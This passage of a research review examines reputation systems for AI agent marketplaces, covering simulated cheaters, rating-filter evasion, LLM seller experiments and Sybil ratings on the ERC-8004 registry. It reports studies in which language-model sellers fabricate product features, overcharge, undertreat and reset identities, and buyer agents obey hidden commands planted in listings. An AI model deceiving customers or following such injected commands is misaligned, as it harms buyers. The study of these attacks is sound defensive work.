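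Delay probably matters more for agents than it did for the simulated sellers, because agents work faster than their customers discover fraud. An agent that takes 500 jobs a day could cheat 7,000 times in the 14 days before the first complaint reached its record. Basic Trunits deals with this by locking up trust until each sale is complete, so the same units can't back two sales at once. It narrowly lost to the delay attack, and only because new accounts came with free units.

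Two thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest, and a different mix would give different percentages. Kerr and Cohen present one run per system, though they report that results varied little between runs. They guessed the attackers' settings and did not tune them, so a determined attacker could probably do better. They describe their evidence as existential, meaning that a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one may only mean that the script was poor. The 35% for Basic Trunits against unequal deals is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove the system safe.

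### Shared testbeds, and why rankings changed

*An Evaluation Framework for Reputation Management Systems*, published the same year (2009), reached a much more favorable conclusion. It tested EigenTrust and a modified version of TNA-SL, a method for combining uncertain opinions, in its own simulator. It found such systems highly effective even against attackers working together, provided that the systems themselves are distributed securely. Kerr and Cohen tested neither formula, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they gave readers little basis for choosing a formula.

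In 2005, Fullam, Klos and colleagues had already observed in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* that trust formulas had multiplied without shared benchmarks. ART gave researchers a common contest in which agents appraised works of art and trust models were compared by their agents' earnings. It was better suited to competitions than to testing attacks. Agents in ART both buy and sell, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a seller's tactic, and all transactions have the same fixed price, so an agent can't build trust on small deals and then cheat on a large one. TREET, a later testbed meant for more general experiments, was developed from the market with the smart cheaters. Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang objected that both testbeds rely mainly on simulation, were not designed for attacks by dishonest raters, and often report a single measure of performance.

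Even a neutral testbed can favour one formula by accident, because a formula only produces scores and a separate rule has to turn them into a choice of seller. In *Decision making matters*, Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues (2013) tested five trust models in the same market of 100 simulated agents and changed only that rule. One rule always picked the agent with the highest score, and the other picked an agent at random, with probability proportional to its score. Each result is an average over 30 runs of 500 rounds, and a higher number means the buyer got better partners.

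| Trust model | Always the top score | In proportion to score |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Beta | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TRAVOS | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.58 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust goes from last place to first. Six of the ten pairs of models change order, so the two rankings are slightly negatively correlated. Beta was the second most accurate model at ranking agents under the second rule, but it still finished last because its scores cluster around 0.5. If a good seller scores 0.55 and a bad one 0.45, choosing between them in proportion to score gives the bad one 45% of the work.

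Jelenc and colleagues also point out that designers tend to choose tests that suit their own models, so the new proposal usually wins. They propose giving every model the same experiences and grading its scores separately from the choices. This allows a fair comparison of formulas, but the harm to a buyer comes from the choices, so a stress test still needs to grade both.

### Calculating the worst lie

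Kerr and Cohen left out dishonest raters. An obvious script for such a rater, always reporting the opposite of the truth, can be surprisingly harmless.

Suppose a buyer has no idea whether a seller is good or bad and asks one past customer at random. A share *h* of the customers are honest. The rest belong to an attacker and tell the truth with probability *q*. The chance that the answer is true is

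*h* + (1 − *h*)*q*.

If only 20% of the customers are honest and the attacker always lies, the answer is true 20% of the time. A buyer who knows this can do the opposite of what it hears and be right 80% of the time. To do the most damage, the attacker should make the answer worth no more than a coin toss. Setting the expression equal to 1/2 gives

*q* = (1/2 − *h*)/(1 − *h*) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

So the worst attacker tells the truth in three answers out of eight. A defence tested only against constant liars could look excellent and still be useless against this mixture. If most customers are honest, the attacker can't reach 1/2 and does best by always lying. With 70% honest customers, the answer is still right 70% of the time, so ratings remain somewhat useful even in the worst case.

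The calculation also casts doubt on a popular script in which a rater tells the truth for months to gain credibility and then starts to lie. The truthful ratings help buyers, so the rater may do less total harm than an attacker that mixes truth and lies from the start. This holds only if every purchase matters equally, since one well-timed lie about a $2,000 contract could outweigh a hundred honest ratings of $20 jobs.

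A worst-case calculation covers only attackers with the powers it assumes. The attacker above can't open new accounts or see how the buyer filters answers, but an adaptive attacker can do both. Suppose a seller has ten honest ratings of 80, and a filter rejects any rating more than 20 points from the current average. If a script posts ten zeros, the filter rejects them all and the average stays at 80. A designer who tested only that script could truthfully report that the filter stopped every attack. But an attacker who knows the rule can post ratings exactly 20 points below the current average. The filter accepts each one, which lowers the average and therefore the lowest rating it will accept next. Ten such ratings bring the average down to about 67.

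*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) sorts known attacks by the parts of a system they target, which gives testers a place to start. But a defence can withstand every attack on such a list and still fail against a small variation. The results for Basic Trunits show how easily an attacker can switch tactics. Tying trust to the value of each sale protected it against unequal deals, but it then failed against re-entry. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2009) saw the lack of unfair ratings from real people as an obstacle to realistic tests, so they collected some through a public "Rating Challenge" and tested their detection method on them. Human contestants can find tactics that someone writing a script would miss, although they may still not find the most damaging ones.

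### What the simulated buyers never read

When a formula fails in one of these markets, the cause is its arithmetic. The unweighted Beta formula gives a seller with twenty small successful jobs and one large fraud a score of 0.913, whether the seller is a person, a script or a language model. Any agent registry that adopts the formula today has the same weakness.

The profit figures are less likely to hold in other settings because they depend on how the simulated buyers behave. Those buyers learn for certain, after 14 days, whether a seller cheated them. A furniture maker, by contrast, may never notice that its invoicing agent took a bribe to approve an inflated invoice. It would then record the fraud as a good job, and the swindler's score would rise from 0.955 to about 0.957 (22/23).

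The simulated buyers also see no Agent Cards or written reviews, sellers can't persuade them, and they always follow the score. Unlike the formula, a language model that reads the record might notice that a seller with 20 tiny jobs is bidding for a contract a hundred times larger. It might equally ignore a score of 0.17 because a few warm reviewers explained the failure away.

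## How language-model agents behave in experimental markets

The simulated buyers and sellers of the 2000s couldn't read or write sales pitches. Researchers have now put language models, which can do both, in both roles. The sellers know the true quality of what they offer. The buyers see the sellers' claims and, in most of these markets, some record of past dealings. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and measures how often sellers lie and how much buyers lose as a result. Because the experimenter also knows the true quality, the count includes lies that no buyer notices.

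### Ratings with and without a deposit

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market called TruthMarketTwin with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, a seller decided what to make and how to advertise it. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The platform set the price by the advertised quality, so a seller could advertise a poor product as good and sell it for $8.

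Buyers learned a product's true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In one version of the market, these ratings were the only protection. In the other, a seller advertising a product as good could also back the claim with a warrant, a deposit of $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if it was false.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
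|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good and keeps the money | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good and loses the deposit | −$2 | $3 |

The results are averages over five runs of each market.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
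| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%, and the buyers' gain nearly doubled. Most of that improvement came from better products rather than fewer lies. Sellers made and honestly sold 365 good products per run instead of 216. At $4 each, the extra sales account for $594 of the buyers' additional $709, while the drop in deception accounts for $127. (A small fall in honest sales of poor products takes away the other $12.)

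Sellers also appear never to have lost a deposit, since the $84 in dishonest profit that Lei and colleagues report equals fourteen deceptive sales at the full $6 margin. Either liars made their false claims without a warrant, or buyers didn't challenge the claims, or the published totals omit the penalties. In the first case, the warrant discouraged some lying without being enforced, but buyers still bought from sellers who wouldn't back their claims.

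A warrant deters lying only if buyers challenge often enough. If they challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the lie earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the honest $4 when *p* is above 1/4. Lei and colleagues give this threshold, but it compares single products. A seller has $18 to spend on production each round, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. If the deposits don't come out of that budget, a full round of lying pays less than a round of selling good products only when

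9(6 − 8*p*) < 4 × 4, or *p* > 0.53.

Buyers would therefore have to challenge more than half of the false claims. In the simulation, they know the truth and can prove it for $1. In the invoicing market, someone would have to prove that the checker missed an inflated invoice, which could cost more than the $20 job.

Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warrants also reduced cheating by language-model sellers facing human buyers, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the buyers being programs. The exact rates are less likely to hold for newer models, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, two years before the study.

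### Bad ratings that cost nothing

Ratings alone had little chance of keeping sellers honest in this market. The buyers had plenty of money and bought everything on offer in every experimental condition. Because prices were fixed and sales were guaranteed, a bad rating did not reduce a seller's income. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would lie about every product in every round.

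The GPT-4o sellers lied in 13% of sales, so they were far more honest than their incentives required. They may have been protecting a reputation they wrongly believed was valuable, since they were told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o buyers failed to punish liars than that ratings can't restrain sellers.

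In every round, the researchers also asked each seller about five ways to exploit a rating system, taken from Kerr and Cohen's work on scripted cheaters. All the sellers said they would sell poor products if the market were about to close, and 63% said they would reset a damaged identity. Only 16% planned to cheat during the delay before ratings appeared. Sellers had to choose between two answers, and some questions were about situations they weren't in, such as cutting prices to build a reputation when sellers couldn't set prices. The sellers' actions are better evidence than these answers, and sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run.

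Another table in the study reports 131.6 falsely advertised products per run, or 26% of listings, in a market with ratings only. That is nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison, and Lei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Bad news in the sellers' chat

To test the sellers under financial pressure, the researchers posted bad news in a chat channel that all the sellers could read. The news was a rise in platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due within a week.

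| News | Deceptive sales, ratings only | Deceptive sales, with warrants | Buyers' gain, ratings only | Buyers' gain, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Under pressure from bad news, sellers with only ratings cheated less than a quarter as often as they did without it. Sellers could talk to one another in the pressure runs, which may explain the drop, but Lei and colleagues contradict themselves on whether sellers could also talk in the main comparison. The effect of the bad news therefore can't be separated from the effect of the conversation.

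The news of a price war was also untrue. The platform fixed every price, and costs and prices stayed the same throughout. Profit margins therefore did not change, although Lei and colleagues suggest that the price war squeezed them and so made warrants less effective. The difference between 9.8 and 8.0 is also too small to interpret with five runs and standard deviations of about 7.

### Sellers who write their own listings

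The GPT-4o sellers could lie only by calling a poor product good. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let sellers write their own listings for products from real brand catalogues. They showed each seller only some of its product's true features, then compared whatever the seller added with the full record. Correct guesses didn't count as fabrication.

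The researchers told four seller models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) to list only features the product really had, but also pressed them to beat their competitors. Fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% across the models. Six wordings of the honesty instruction gave rates between 43% and 93%. Only one wording helped much, a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty. It lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but left Gemma at 81% and Llama at 72%.

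These rates depend on how the researchers applied the pressure. One version of the prompt made beating competitors the seller's only objective, and the other told it to ignore generic disclaimers. A model could reasonably treat the request for honesty as one of those disclaimers. Real operators may well give such contradictory orders, but the rates don't measure how often an agent lies when its operator clearly wants the truth.

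Language models acting as buyers usually chose a listing with invented features over an honest listing for the same product. Llama did so nearly every time, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at least 95% of the time, and Gemma 80% of the time when there was one invented feature. The buyers had no ratings and no way to check a claim, so choosing the listing with more features was reasonable. A purchasing agent that compares invoicing agents by their cards alone also lacks ratings and a way to check claims.

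### A penalty that forgives some complaints

A platform usually can't check sellers' claims either. It sees complaints, and some of those come from satisfied customers by mistake. Yang and colleagues give each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which recovers a little in each round and falls with a penalty:

new *r* = *r* + *ρ*(1 − *r*) − penalty.

The simplest penalty is *cD*, where *D* is the share of customers who complain and *c* is the strength. Suppose an honest invoicing agent draws false complaints from 5% of its customers, the strength is 0.5 and the recovery rate *ρ* is 0.1. The agent loses 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 each round. Its reputation settles where the recovery equals the loss:

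0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.025, so *r* = 0.75.

An agent that has never cheated anyone stays at 3.75 stars out of five. If the platform doubles the strength of its deterrent against lying, the agent's rating settles at 0.5, and at a strength of 2 it ends up at zero.

The alternative that Yang and colleagues propose is called CARP, and it changes the penalty to

*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

The threshold *τ* is the rate of complaints that the platform ignores. They set it at 7.5%, half as high again as the rate of false complaints, so the honest agent in the example pays nothing and returns to five stars. The factor 1 + *λr* makes the penalty grow with reputation. They set *λ* at about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints costs a seller at the top of the scale 4.6 times as much as one at the bottom. If 30% of a top-rated swindler's customers complain, a flat penalty of strength 0.5 takes away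 0.15, and CARP takes away

0.5 × 4.6 × 0.225 ≈ 0.52.

The increase occurs because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so fewer of the buyers it misleads complain. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is an assumption. A platform can't estimate that size from complaints alone, because it never learns which buyers were misled.

In simulations with 30 sellers, CARP gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty, 96% under a version of the Beta formula and 89% under CARP without the threshold. The simulation uses a formula to lower a seller's sales when its reputation falls, so these figures assume that buyers respond to reputation.

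### What made the sellers stop lying

If sellers who lie make fewer sales, buyers are better protected even if those sellers never become honest. Yang and colleagues compared four groups to test whether losing sales also made sellers more honest.

| Penalty | Text added to the seller's instructions | Change in fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Baseline |
| None | A neutral suggestion to review its work | Almost none |
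| CARP | The same neutral suggestion | Almost none |
| CARP | A note about its falling reputation and sales | 17 to 62 percentage points lower |

The penalty alone had almost no effect on fabrication. Sellers kept lying even as they lost reputation and customers. They changed only when they received SPARC, a note that software adds after a seller's score falls. The note attributes the fall to the seller's last change to its listing and includes a request to reverse that change. Fabrication stayed at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma when sellers had a lasting reminder, but without one they began lying again once their scores recovered.

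Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because sellers who could lie without penalty never received the note. But the note is close to an order. They mention that when a version of it appeared in every round, sellers became honest even where lying carried no penalty, as they would if they were simply obeying. The experiment shows that these models didn't work out for themselves why they were losing customers, but not that they cared about the loss once somebody explained it.

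The seller's operator controls the seller's instructions, and an operator who profits from false claims has no reason to add the note.

### Trying to stay under the threshold

A seller that knows about CARP's threshold can try to lie without triggering a penalty. Yang and colleagues told sellers that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints, without giving the figure, and instructed them to stay just below it. The models went far over, fabricating 47 to 77% of their added claims. They lost their reputations and misled 24 to 35% of buyers. Results were similar with the Beta formula, but such sellers misled 52 to 71% of buyers under a method that waits for complaints to build up before acting.

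A seller that calculated perfectly would do better. If *f* is the share of its claims that are false, *a* is the chance that a misled buyer complains and *b* is the rate of false complaints, it stays exactly at the threshold when

*af* + *b*(1 − *f*) = *τ*, so *f* = (*τ* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

With *τ* at 7.5%, *b* at 5% and *a* at 55%, the seller can fabricate 5% of its claims indefinitely without penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that, under their own settings, such a seller would mislead 2.3% of buyers. The figure rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if false complaints quadruple. The method fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

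Calling the perfect calculator the worst case is correct only for sellers who want to keep their reputation. The clumsy sellers misled at least ten times as many buyers. A swindler who could return under a new name would have no reason to stay under the threshold, but the simulated sellers couldn't do this.

The tests also leave out false complaints by rivals. An honest agent with 5% false complaints is only 2.5 percentage points below the threshold, so a modest number of additional false complaints from rivals could push it over. A five-star agent would then lose the most from the penalty.

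### Experts who know what the customer needs

Some sellers know which service the buyer needs, as well as the quality of what they sell. Suppose some batches of invoices need a quick check and others need a full audit, and only the invoicing agent can tell which. It could do a quick check on a batch that needs an audit, or charge for an audit after doing only a quick check. The same problem arises with doctors and car mechanics.

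In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Half of the buyers' problems were small and half big. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth $10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

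Each market lasted 16 rounds, and there were 15 markets per condition. In half of the conditions, buyers could recognise sellers they had used before, while in the others the sellers' labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else, so reputation meant only a buyer's own experience with that seller.

Erlei and Meub compare the results with an experiment on human volunteers that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. In the table, undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, and efficiency is roughly the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved. Each cell shows the figure without reputation first, then the figure with it.

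| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% | 13% → 14% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 99.8% → 87% | 62% → 100% | 47% → 78% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% | 50% → 19% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% | 89% → 85% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% | 87% → 85% |

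Reputation reduced both kinds of fraud among humans, but among the agents it helped a little in some cases and did harm in others. When buyers could recognise sellers, their total income over the 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184 with sellers that had no stated goal, but fell from $160 to $55 with self-interested sellers. Buyers facing self-interested sellers would have made $102 by staying out of the market.

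The overcharging figures for sellers with no stated goal need particular caution. They rise from 62% to 100% with reputation in the comparison above, but in a separate statistical analysis Erlei and Meub find that reputation slightly reduced the intention to overcharge. That analysis covers what sellers intended to do with every possible customer, while the comparison may count only completed sales. This could explain the discrepancy, but Erlei and Meub don't discuss it.

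Human sellers were somewhat more honest in markets with reputation, although in theory it shouldn't have mattered. Everyone knew that the market would end after round 16, so sellers had no reason to be honest in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Buyers in the agents' markets gave sellers little reason to be honest, because they chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. The average active seller there served about three of the four buyers, twice as many as in the human markets.

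The comparison with humans isn't exact. Human sellers, unlike the agents, could earn money by staying out of the market. The agents were also instructed to act as participants in an experiment, and their prompt included a reminder that they had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem.

One sentence about the seller's goal cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to a few per cent, a far larger effect than reputation had. By contrast, honesty instructions had little effect on the sellers who wrote their own listings. The two studies used different models and also different kinds of instruction. Erlei and Meub replaced the seller's goal with a fairer one, while Yang and colleagues added a request for honesty to a prompt that still included an instruction to win.

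### Fake awards and fake crowds

A seller can also invent its reputation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors in which buyers' agents search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. They had one business add fake credentials to its description, such as restaurant awards and a health rating, and fake social proof, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and an invented review. They also tried hidden commands telling the buyers' agents to choose the business.

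| Buyer's model | Fake credentials and social proof | Hidden commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strongest command, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the false business | Often all payments to the false business |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clearly more payments | Often all payments |
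| Qwen3-4B | Clearly more payments | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

Fake awards had little effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash's choices here, but it chose listings with invented features at least 95% of the time in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because an award didn't help the restaurant buyers, who wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, while an invented feature looks like something the buyer wants. A claim such as "detects inflated invoices" may therefore influence a model even if "award-winning" doesn't.

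The market had no rating system, so the buyers couldn't check the claim of 50,000 customers against a record. The trials measure how easily a boast about reputation sways a buyer, not how well a buyer uses genuine ratings.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model was biased toward the first offer it received. Buyers accepted that offer 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to false claims, always took the first offer in some conditions. When the researchers increased the search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, the buyers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

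### Why the studies disagree about reputation

Studies differ on whether reputation disciplines agents. Lei and colleagues report that sellers exploit rating systems, while Erlei and Meub find mixed effects. Yang and colleagues conclude that a well-designed penalty can make sellers honest, but only with their note. The experiments use different models and market rules, and they also differ in how long ratings take to appear and how much attention buyers give them.

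The choice of model explains less of the agents' behaviour than one might expect. With the same model, GPT-5.1, recognisable sellers made buyers much better or much worse off, depending on one sentence about the seller's goal. Without the note, the penalty failed with all four models that Yang and colleagues tried. But models differ in how strongly they respond to the note, which cut fabrication by 17 percentage points in one and 62 in another.

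Market rules explain more of the sellers' dishonesty, but not all of it. In TruthMarketTwin, a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales, so ratings gave sellers no financial reason to be honest. In the CARP market, a formula made liars lose sales, but that wasn't enough to change their behaviour.

Nobody has properly tested the effect of delayed feedback. Lei and colleagues built a lag into their ratings but never varied its length, and ratings in their market carried no penalty for sellers, however quickly they arrived. Buyers in the expert market learned their own payoffs at the end of each round, and most sellers without a fairer goal still cheated. Fast feedback is therefore not enough to prevent cheating, although a long delay could make things worse, as it did in Kerr and Cohen's simulations.

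The explanation that fits the evidence best is that buyers paid too little attention to sellers' records. GPT-4o buyers bought everything, GPT-5.1 buyers followed the price, and the restaurant buyers took the first offer. Sellers with bad records did not reliably lose customers in any of these markets. A direct test would keep the same sellers and replace half of the buyers with a simple program that refuses anyone with a poor record. If sellers became more honest, that would indicate that the original buyers' inattention had allowed the dishonesty.

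Reputation might not discipline dishonest sellers even if buyers avoid them, because the sellers also have to realise why they are losing business. The sellers in the CARP market did not realise this until they received the note. An operator who reads the accounts might realise it sooner and change the agent's instructions, but none of these simulations includes an operator.

### Prices, endings and honest raters

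These results come from a handful of models, none of them released in 2026, and often from very few runs. Two of the three studies with a reputation system each use a single model (GPT-4o in one, GPT-5.1 in the other), so they can't show whether their findings hold for other language models.

Prices are fixed in TruthMarketTwin, which removes another way for reputation to work. A seller with a bad record never has to offer discounts, and an honest newcomer can't attract its first customers with a low price. Sellers in the CARP market also compete through their claims rather than their prices. In the expert market, sellers do set prices, and buyers put up with fraud because prices were low. Adding price competition to the other markets could therefore either weaken or strengthen reputation.

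Sellers in TruthMarketTwin and the expert market also knew when trading would end, which gave them a reason to cheat that an invoicing agent with no set end date wouldn't have.

The main limitation of TruthMarketTwin is that sellers couldn't open fake accounts. Every rating came from a buyer that had made a purchase, and the researchers asked buyers to rate honestly. Sellers could abandon a bad record, but they couldn't create fake positive ratings or pay for complaints about a rival. An experimenter would have to allow these attacks before the results could apply to an open registry such as ERC-8004, where a rater needn't have bought anything.

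## What the public record of a live rating registry shows

ERC-8004 lets people open fake accounts, which the simulated sellers couldn't do. The blockchain keeps a public copy of every registration and rating, so researchers can study how people have used this option.

Xiong and colleagues collected the registry's complete record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from its launch on each blockchain to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files that the entries point to, noted the fee for each transaction and gathered payments made through x402. Because they had every entry, the counts have no sampling error. The meaning of an entry is still uncertain, because the blockchain records that an address gave an agent a rating of 100, but not who controls the address or whether the agent did any work.

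| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

### Registered agents and working agents

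Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that listed a service, such as an A2A address or a website. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the count required only that the file list one, so some of the addresses may not work. The count may also exclude working agents, because the test for a valid file was strict about one identifying line, and a quarter of the agents on Base had a file that failed it.

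Most of BSC's agents have a valid file, which makes it look healthier, but many of the files are copies. A single description, of an AI-driven trading agent with a reputation on the blockchain, appears in the files of 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC.

On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of them. Part of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their users, although it looks like a few operators posing as many. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues traced several such cases and concluded that a platform can register many agents without running them all.

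Only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had returned to the registration after setting it up, for example to edit the file or reply to a review. This is a harsh measure, because an invoicing agent could serve customers for months without its owner changing anything in the registry.

An independent count also found that the registry is little used on Ethereum. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, analysed that blockchain up to 9 June 2026. It found that 95.19% of agents had no client, the standard's word for an address that leaves ratings. The other 4.8% had been rated, which matches the share that Xiong and colleagues found four weeks earlier. About 89% of these rated agents had exactly one client, so each agent's whole reputation came from a single address.

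OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rate one another. A reader replied that agents may cooperate a lot without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation and suggested that Ethereum's fees discourage people from recording their activity, since Base has lower fees and far more ratings. But low fees also make it cheap to invent ratings, and the details of the ratings on Base suggest that many have little to do with customers.

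### Ratings without customers

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (41%) had no link to a registration file at the end of the study. Without a file, an agent has no published name, description or contact address, so the furniture maker could not have found it through the registry and hired it. A real customer would have had to know about the agent from somewhere else.

Raters can attach proof of payment or a task reference, but 98.7% of the ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC had neither.

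Customers may not attach a receipt to their rating, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever paid anybody through x402. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check was generous because it counted a payment to any recipient. The researchers couldn't require a payment to the rated agent, since several agents may share a wallet and some payments pass through a common escrow account, which holds the money until the job is done. But the check missed customers who paid by another method, used a free service, or paid from one address and rated from another. The result therefore shows that very few ratings can be tied to a purchase, but it doesn't establish that very few raters were customers.

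The numbers in the ratings also measure different things, as the standard permits. These are some of the labels that reviewers used.

| Label | Blockchain | Ratings | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| personality | BSC | 5,309 | 70 | 65 to 95 |
| review | Ethereum | 19 | 4 | 3 to 100 |
| miner-vouch | Base | 957 | 1 | Always 1 |
| trade | Base | 2,946 | 0 | Always 0 |
| revenues | Base | 732 | 1,661.5 | 50 to 4,971 |
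| identity | Base | 11 | −10 | −10 to 20 |

Suppose one reviewer gives an invoicing agent 100 for trust, another records a 1 because its server responded, and a third reports revenue of $1,640. The agent's average is 580. A buyer could discard impossible scores like the 1,640, since only 764 ratings on Base are above 100. The small numbers are a bigger problem because they look like ordinary bad ratings. A 1 that means the server responded lowers the average as much as a 1 out of 100 from a very dissatisfied customer.

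Reading one label at a time does not always help. Under the label "review", some people on Ethereum evidently rated out of five and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain. If ratings reflected quality, an agent that scored well on one chain should tend to score well on another. They found no significant correlation. Owners declare which registrations belong to the same agent, and nobody verifies this, so some pairs may be false. Still, the result gives a buyer no reason to think the scores carry much information.

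### The price of a score above 90

To price an attack, Xiong and colleagues divided the fee for each transaction that left a rating by the number of ratings in it, then converted the result to dollars at that hour's exchange rate. They also calculated how many ratings an attacker would need to push an agent's average past 90. One rating was enough for the median agent. The median cost was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

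For comparison, the researchers estimated how much agents on Base had earned through x402. Among agents with at least one payment that could be matched to them, the median had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median income was therefore 259 times the cost of the attack. Past income isn't the amount that a swindler could steal, though, and the estimate leaves out payments to shared wallets and through the escrow account. Most of the paid agents would also have offered a thief very little if half of them had earned 70 cents or less.

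The measurements show that an attacker can fake a reputation for a quarter of a cent, but not whether anyone has lost money by believing a fake one. Reading a score normally leaves no trace on a blockchain, so this data can't show whether any purchasing agent has ever hired a seller because of its average rating.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

An owner who wants to rate his own agent has to use another address. A new address starts out empty and can't pay the fee for a rating until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's currency. If the swindler opens 200 addresses to praise his invoicing agent, the easiest way to fund them is from his main account, and the blockchain permanently records those transfers. Xiong and colleagues used them to group reviewers:

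1. They listed every address that had left a rating.
2. For each address, they found the first account to send it any of the blockchain's currency.
3. They set aside cases in which this first funder was a contract and not an ordinary account that someone controls with a private key.
4. If the funder was itself a reviewer, they looked up its first funder too, and continued back to the start of the chain.
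5. They grouped reviewers whose chains started from the same account. An address that appeared on two blockchains counted as one account, so a group could span both.

The study flagged reviewers as Sybils if they shared a starting account with others. It flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. On BSC, only 45 addresses were flagged, but they wrote 96.3% of the ratings.

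Some of the groups gave ratings that are hard to explain as independent opinion. On BSC, 20 reviewers who shared one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total. Of these ratings, 73.2% were exactly 70. On their busiest day, the reviewers posted 6,295 ratings, or one about every 14 seconds.

A group on Ethereum was much smaller but kept returning to the same targets. Xiong and colleagues measure this with

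repeated share = 1 − (different reviewer–agent pairs)/(ratings).

Nine reviewers with the same funder left 90 ratings for three agents. There are only 27 possible reviewer-agent pairs, so 70% of the ratings (1 − 27/90) repeated an earlier pair. Nearly 89% of the scores were 100. This pattern is consistent with reviewers colluding to praise the agents, or with one person using nine accounts to do so.

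The clearest pattern comes from Base, where an operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a perfect 100. After that, 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Of those 79, 56 had identical histories of eight transactions followed by ten ratings in a row.

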